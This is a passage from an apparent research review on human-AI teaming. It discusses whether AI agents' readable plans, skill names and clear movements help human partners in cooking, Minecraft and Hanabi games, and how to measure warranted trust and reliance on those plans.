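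People who saw the program's forecasts rated their ability to predict the agent's intentions higher than people in either of the other groups rated theirs. The study didn't test their predictions, so this is only their own impression. In their overall tests, the researchers also treated every game as independent, although each person played several. The comparisons that show the improvement in four kitchens each cover a single agent in a single kitchen, so they avoid this problem.

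The result differs sharply from the burger game's, where teams whose agent could send written messages scored no better than the others. Arrows on the floor appear where the player is already looking and don't need to be read. But they show only moves, so the player has to work out what the moves are for. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version could show the agent's current goal, which would be much like showing a skill name, but they haven't tested this.

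### Novices and experts

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of skill names in a shared task. A person and an AI agent built a house from 89 objects in the building game Minecraft. The agent collected materials and made certain items, while the person could also collect materials but had to do all the building. Both could use a shared chest. The person could always see the agent's view in a corner of the screen.

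The researchers compared three displays. The first gave no further information about the agent. The second gave a short phrase for what the agent was doing, such as "Chop Birch Wood", which is in effect a skill name. The third showed the agent's decision tree and highlighted the branch in use. Each tree had only four possible outcomes.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the video stopped for multiple-choice questions about what was happening, how the agent made decisions and what it would do next. The displays did not significantly affect how well people knew what was happening, presumably because people could see both players' screens. Both the phrase and the tree helped people understand the agent's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions compared with no display.

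Skill names may still be useful for prediction. Paleja and colleagues don't report a significant difference in prediction between the phrase and the tree. Some of their prediction questions were also about what the agent would do if the situation changed, or what would make it take a particular action. A decision tree contains the answers to these questions, while "Chop Birch Wood" describes only what the agent is doing now.

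In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house with the agent as quickly as they could. Each person first built the same house alone, then built it with the agent once for each display. The researchers told them they would work with three different agents, but the agent was the same each time.

The effect depended on how fast people were at the game. Paleja and colleagues noticed that the times for building alone fell into two clusters, and called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with the phrase than with the tree or no display. The tree did not significantly help them. Experts took longer with a display than without one.

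The researchers think experts already had a good idea of what a helpful agent would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. Some participants also saw a second panel with the agent's guess about what the human was doing, such as "Human is Building". Consistent with the researchers' explanation, experts were significantly slower with the second panel than without it, while novices' times did not differ significantly.

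The difference between novices and experts is tentative, because Paleja and colleagues divided people into these groups after seeing the data, and both groups were small. Even the "novices" knew the game fairly well. A new experiment that sorted people in advance might find a smaller difference.

The phrase sped up novices without clearly helping people to predict the agent. These results are compatible, because someone who knows that the agent is chopping birch can go and mine stone without knowing what the agent will do next. Jobs in Minecraft can also last much longer than a skill in Overcooked, which may take about two seconds, so the novices had more time to read a phrase and benefit from it.

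In Siu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment, 29 people played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, an agent whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. The participants didn't know which agent they were playing with, and neither agent explained its strategy. The participants' scores with the two agents did not differ significantly.

People nevertheless preferred SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they understood better and which was more reliable, with mental workload the only exception. The 19 people who rated themselves as more experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One player complained that when given information, the agent "just throws it away".

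Siu and colleagues suggest that experts struggle more because they rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner that follows unfamiliar conventions. More experienced players scored higher with SmartBot (correlation 0.25). With Other-Play, the correlation was 0.19 and not statistically significant. The two correlations are too close to show that experience was less useful with Other-Play, so the experts' ratings are better evidence of their difficulty than their scores.

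An agent can therefore be hard to understand without clearly lowering the score. Three people reached 24 points with Other-Play, one point short of a perfect game, and all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, says that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot, but the paper reports only a preference across the group. A later experiment with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), also found that game score predicted people's preferences less well than some other measures, such as the variety of the agent's actions.

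Experts did worse with more information in Minecraft, but in Hanabi they disliked a partner they couldn't understand. A difference between the agents may explain this. Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft agent did roughly what an experienced player would expect, while Other-Play, the Hanabi agent, could follow conventions that players couldn't learn from playing with people. Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game, but Siu and colleagues' participants had no chance to do so. Experts might therefore benefit from a short statement of an agent's unusual conventions, even if a constant display of its current skill slows them down. No one has tested this combination.

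### Clear movement between AI teammates

An agent can save its team time by taking a longer route that makes its destination clearer. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two AI agents have to meet at one of several exits, but only the leader knows which one. If the leader takes the shortest route, two exits look equally likely for the first five steps, so the follower trails behind and the two make 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer route that rules out the other exit sooner, the follower can take a shortcut, and the total drops to 16.

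*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) tested the idea more widely, but only with simulated teammates, so the results don't show how people would respond to clear movement. In each team, the leader knew the order in which the two agents had to reach a series of targets, and the follower had to infer the next target from the leader's movements.

One leader learned to finish the task as quickly as possible. The other learned from a reward equal to the probability that an observer would assign to the true target after seeing the leader's latest action. This second leader gets less reward for moving towards two adjacent apples than for approaching one of them from the far side, because a move towards both would suit either target.

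In one task, the agents had to collect six food items together. Teams with the clear leader finished significantly sooner in five of seven grid sizes. In the other two, they took about 38 steps instead of 39 (the smallest grid) and 54 instead of 55 (a medium-sized one). Followers identified the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner with the clear leader in the three largest grids. In the smallest grid, this gain was much smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although Faria and colleagues count it as significant.

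In the other task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that ran away from them. The team with the clear leader needed about 90 steps in the smallest grid, compared with 113 for the other team. In the two larger grids, the teams took about the same time. The researchers suspect that a leader that moves directly towards the prey makes up for being harder to follow by giving the prey less time to gather or escape.

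The hunting results also show that a teammate can understand a plan sooner without the team finishing sooner. In the medium grid, followers identified the next prey significantly earlier with the clear leader, but the team took just as long to catch all the prey. The leader's clearer movements presumably used up the time the follower saved.

The simulated followers always watched the leader and updated their beliefs after every step, which people can't be relied on to do. Fisac and colleagues' test with the power sources is still the best evidence that clear movement helps people act in time. Faria and colleagues mainly add that the benefit depends on the task, even when the observer is never distracted.

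### When knowing the plan pays

Knowing an agent's plan is most useful when the agent could plausibly do several things, when each partner's best move depends on what the other does, and when the partner still has time to respond. The earlier rule for detours can be extended to cover all three conditions. As before, *d* is the drop in the chance of a wrong guess and *w* is the number of steps a wrong guess costs the team. If the partner is able to respond in time with probability *r*, and taking in the information costs *k* steps, the team's average gain is

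*r* × *d* × *w* − *k*

In the junction example, *d* was 0.4, *w* was 8 and *k* was 2. The team therefore gains 1.2 steps on average if the partner can always respond in time. If the partner can respond in time only half the time, the team loses 0.4 steps on average, even though the message is just as clear and accurate. The message is worthwhile only if the partner can respond in time more than 62.5% of the time.

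When the agent has only one sensible plan, the partner would have guessed it anyway, so *d* is close to zero. This may be why experts in Minecraft gained nothing from the displays. When the partners rarely affect each other, *w* is close to zero, as it probably was in Clear Division. In Hanabi, by contrast, the agent could follow either of two equally good conventions, players could lose the game after a few misunderstandings, and they had plenty of time to use what they had read.

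The evidence is better for the first two conditions than for the third. Wang and colleagues compared kitchens that differed in how many reasonable plans they allowed and how much the cooks got in each other's way. None of these experiments changed only the speed of the game. The benefit was large in the turn-based game and absent in the burger game, but the two games also differed in what people read, how often they had to read it and where it appeared on the screen.

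## Whether readable plans earn warranted trust

In the junction example, a partner saved time by believing an announcement that was right 90% of the time. If it had been right only half the time, believing it would have saved nothing, but it would have looked the same on the screen. A readable plan helps a partner only if they rely on it about as much as its accuracy warrants.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

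*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) treats *trust* as an attitude towards an AI system and *reliance* as behaviour, such as adopting its advice. The two often go together, but one can change without the other. For example, commands in Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-turning task raised reliance on the robot but not trust in it.

*Warranted trust* is reliance on an agent that matches how reliable the agent is. A questionnaire or a record of what the human partner did can't establish it without a measure of the agent's reliability.

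*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, summarises Lee and See's influential account, in which trust in automation depends on how people perceive its performance, process and purpose. A readable plan mostly shows people the agent's process, meaning how it intends to do the job, and reveals much less about its performance. The study adds that when a system acts instead of advising, people also have to judge whether it should have acted at all.

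If a designer replaces the label "onion, left pot" with "I'll fetch an onion from the near pile and add it to the left pot, which needs one more," the cook fails as often as before, because the part of the agent that moves the cook hasn't changed. But a reader may take the detail and sensible order as signs of competence, since a person who can explain a job clearly can often do it. A language model can write a clear plan even when the agent can't carry it out, and the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their own plans.

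### Trusting plausible plans

He and colleagues tested whether people can tell good plans from flawed ones. They recruited 248 participants online to work with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model in 2025. For each of six everyday tasks, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. Participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

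After seeing a plan, participants said whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. They answered a similar question about the execution. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct. They counted trust in a plan as *calibrated* if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower.

The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor its execution. The share who trusted each flawed plan is worked out from the calibration scores.

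| Task | Perceived risk | Plan score | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | High | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | High | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | High | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Low | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Low | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust in the plans hardly varied with their quality. Among participants who could see the plans but not edit them, about 87% trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the sound ones. The average calibration score across the study was 0.50, the same score someone would get by trusting all six plans.

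He and colleagues think the flawed plans misled people because they were plausible. The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. The currency plan, for example, put both transactions in one step. That reads well in English, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. To spot the problem, participants had to remember this rule from a tutorial.

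This explanation is reasonable, but the study didn't test it directly, which would require showing some people the same flawed plans in a clumsier form. The three tasks that people saw as risky were also the three with flawed plans, so the study can't fully separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Trust in the plan did correlate more strongly with perceived risk (−0.29) than with the plan's quality (0.06).

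The calibration score also depends on whether a plan was sound, even when the result didn't match. People who trusted the flawed credit card plan counted as wrong, although it usually led to the right result. The trip plan was sound, so people who trusted it counted as right, even though the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Judging people by the results instead wouldn't make them look much better, since between 79% and 94% trusted each plan while success ranged from 0% to 98%.

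Seeing the assistant carry out the plan didn't prevent misplaced trust either. In the trip task, more than half of these 63 people trusted a wrong result.

### Editing plans and approving steps

People might look at a plan more critically if they work on it, so He and colleagues let about half the participants edit the plans by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action before the assistant took it. This created four groups of 60 to 64 people.

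| What people could do | Average plan score | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Neither edit nor approve | 3.8 | 54% |
| Approve or correct actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement reliably improved calibration or overall success. Editing helped the currency plan a little, raising correct results from none to between 10% and 13%, but it made good plans worse. The alarm plan started out perfect, and its success rate fell from about 92% to 79% when people could edit it.

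Approving actions helped more in the trip task, where people could reject an unsuitable itinerary. Success rose from about 5% to 23%, so most people still missed the problem. One participant who found the planning difficult "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and people who could edit were less confident in the plans. Their confidence was lower for sound and flawed plans alike, so it didn't help them decide which ones to trust.

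These results suggest that it is better for an AI cook to let its partner correct a specific action than to ask them to approve a whole plan in advance. The partner can more easily notice that the cook is about to put a fourth onion in a full pot than find the same mistake in a written plan. But a partner moving at six steps a second doesn't have time to approve every skill.

Another approach is to ask people a question that makes them think about the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people reviewing AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The draft always followed the plan, so it contained the error too.

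One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions worked best. The group that answered it accepted flawed work least often, and significantly less often than the group that considered a change to the plan. But it didn't do significantly better than the group that only clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that asking the question helps. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, although those who answered it accepted flawed work most often.

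The study's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts its raw data. The group asked about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw data but the least accurate in the model. The model reverses the order of all four groups, and also reverses whether people did better on tasks with or without errors. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the model. Until someone clears this up, designers have little reason to add questions about assumptions to a plan.

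Careful review also takes a long time. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 volunteers at an industrial research laboratory revised plans, some of which contained errors, for several AI agents. Their sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, including the surveys.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Other kinds of text besides plans can also raise reliance on an AI system without making it more reliable. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions, along with answers from an AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this and never learned which. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

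The last column of the table is the average of people's accuracy on the questions that Theta got right and those it got wrong.

| What came with the answer | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

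Explanations made people more confident and more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. The explanations were written to support whichever answer Theta gave, much as a language model can write a sensible-looking plan based on a mistake.

When people saw no explanation or sources, they agreed with Theta's wrong answers more than its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Easier questions might give quite different percentages.

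Sources were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers while raising agreement with right ones. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and fake or broken links would probably not have helped. However, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

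Contradictions also made people more cautious. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so something else about those questions could partly explain the difference.

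The best design depends on how often the system is right. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 66% with explanations, 65% with sources and 69% with both. Explanations therefore do less harm when a system is usually right, but a designer has to know how often it is right before adding them.

In a kitchen, the equivalent of a source is something the partner can check at a glance. An agent that announces "left pot full" could highlight the pot. It could also show its route next to the skill name, so that a partner who reads "fetch dish" but sees a line leading to the onions knows something is wrong. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a designer should leave such contradictions visible, or even draw attention to them, rather than hide them behind a smoother explanation.

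### Preferring an agent is different from trusting it

Liking an AI teammate is different from being willing to rely on it, but studies often combine the two judgements. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* examines whether measurable features of an agent's play predict how people rate it. In the experiment, 241 people each played Hanabi with two of eight AI agents. They played four games with each agent, the first for practice.

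After their games with an agent, participants rated statements about it. The researchers added six of these ratings into a "teamwork rating", their main measure of preference. They then correlated this rating with the team's score and with features of the agent's play that they had measured in games between AI agents. They reported the results with and without one agent that chose its moves at random, because it was so unlike the others.

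| Feature | Correlation, all eight agents | Correlation without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unfamiliar AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How closely each move was tied to the previous player's move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often it discarded a card it knew it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |

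Even without the random agent, the final score predicted people's ratings less well than the variety of the agent's actions or how closely successive moves were linked. The researchers fitted a curve for the links between moves because they expected people to prefer moderate linkage. No feature predicted the ratings well. A correlation of 0.33 explains only about 11% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.20 explains about 4%.

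The effects of different features of play on the ratings are also hard to separate. Each agent has one value for each feature, so without the random agent there are only seven values to compare. If people happened to like two or three agents for some other reason, any feature those agents shared would appear to predict the ratings.

These results also don't show whether people trusted the agents they preferred. One of the six statements in the teamwork rating was about trusting the agent to do the right thing, and another was about its predictability. At the end, participants said which agent they preferred and which they trusted more, but the paper reports only the sum of these two answers and five others. Reporting the two separately would show how often people preferred one agent but trusted the other more.

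Even a separate trust rating would measure only how much people felt they trusted an agent. To find out whether that trust was warranted, the researchers would have needed to record whether people followed the agent's hints more often when the hints were sound.

The study shows that people notice obvious blunders. Participants could press a button when the agent's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card that the agent's information already showed was unplayable. In games between AI agents, such plays made up about 1% of moves or fewer. A cook that carries a dish to an empty pot may make the same kind of impression, even if it is usually reliable.

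### When checking is worth the time

The right amount of reliance depends on how serious mistakes are as well as how often they happen. Suppose an AI cook announces 100 skills and carries out 80 as named. In 20 of the 100 cases, acting on a wrong name would waste ten of the team's steps, perhaps because the cook's partner has carried a dish across the kitchen for nothing. In the other 80, it would waste two. The 20 wrong names are spread evenly, so four fall among the ten-step cases and 16 among the two-step cases.

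The partner can check a name by waiting one step to see which way the cook goes. Assume that this always reveals a mistake in time. (All these costs are invented.)

| What the partner does | Steps spent checking | Steps lost to wrong names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the name | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Checks only the costly cases | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Checks every case | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A check is worthwhile if

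(1 − name accuracy) × cost of a mistake > cost of a check

If the skill names are 80% accurate and a check takes one step, the partner should check whenever a mistake would add more than five steps. If the cook instead carried out 95 of the 100 skills as named, with its five mistakes spread in the same way, always relying on the name would add 18 steps, while checking by the same five-step rule would add 28. A partner who never checks would then be right, although never checking wasted steps with the less reliable cook.

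*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interpretive study of 192 users, found that people often verified answers that mattered to them professionally or personally and accepted answers to everyday questions without checking.

This only works if people know where the mistakes that lose the most steps occur. If 12 of the cook's 20 wrong names, rather than four, fell among the cases where a mistake loses many steps, overall accuracy would still be 80%. But always relying on the name would lose 136 steps, while checking it in those cases would lose only 36. An agent's designer should therefore tell partners which names are least reliable, as well as the agent's average accuracy.

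### How to judge whether trust is warranted

A designer can test whether partners rely on the name an agent announces by recording what they do when it should affect their choice. At the junction, for example, the agent announces "left path" and the partner must choose a path before seeing which way the agent turns. Taking the right-hand path counts as relying on the announcement. Some trials should have no announcement, because people may prefer the right-hand path anyway.

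The agent should carry out most of its announced plans and break some of them, in situations that are otherwise as similar as possible. The designer then compares how often people rely on the accurate and inaccurate announcements.

| Partner | Relied on accurate announcements | Relied on inaccurate announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 93% |
| Ben | 90% | 45% |
| Chloe | 50% | 48% |

Ben has found a way to tell when the agent is likely to be wrong. Perhaps he ignores "fetch onion" when every pot is full. Ana and Chloe either can't tell or had no clues to use. If the agent is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm, Ana's reliance may still be warranted, and Chloe would be wasting good information. Chloe's caution would make more sense with an agent that is often wrong.

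To separate these possibilities, the designer should run the test with a more reliable and a less reliable version of the agent, each with a different group of people. If both groups rely on the announcements equally after the same amount of practice, their reliance doesn't depend on how reliable the agent is. Another comparison could keep the agent the same but show some people short names and others a fluent plan. If the plan increases reliance on accurate and inaccurate announcements alike, people are probably responding to how it is written.

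The designer should then repeat the test after an obvious failure, such as a cook that announces "serve soup" and then carries away an onion. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports that a single misjudged intervention by an AI assistant sharply reduced people's trust. Language models used as judges were more tolerant of some misjudgements, so they would be poor substitutes for people in this part of the test.

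How much reliance should fall after a failure depends on the human partner's experience with the agent. Someone who has seen the agent do what it announced 80 times out of 100 should lower their estimate of its accuracy from 80% to 79% after one more failure. A newcomer who has seen it do so four times out of five should lower theirs from 80% to 67%. A comparison group that sees no failure would show how much reliance changes with practice alone. Testing everyone again after another 20 or so announcements would show whether reliance recovers when the agent goes back to doing what it says.

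Researchers should also break down the results by skill name. If only "serve soup" is unreliable in the agent's log, a partner who starts checking that name but still acts on "fetch onion" has learned the right lesson from the failure.
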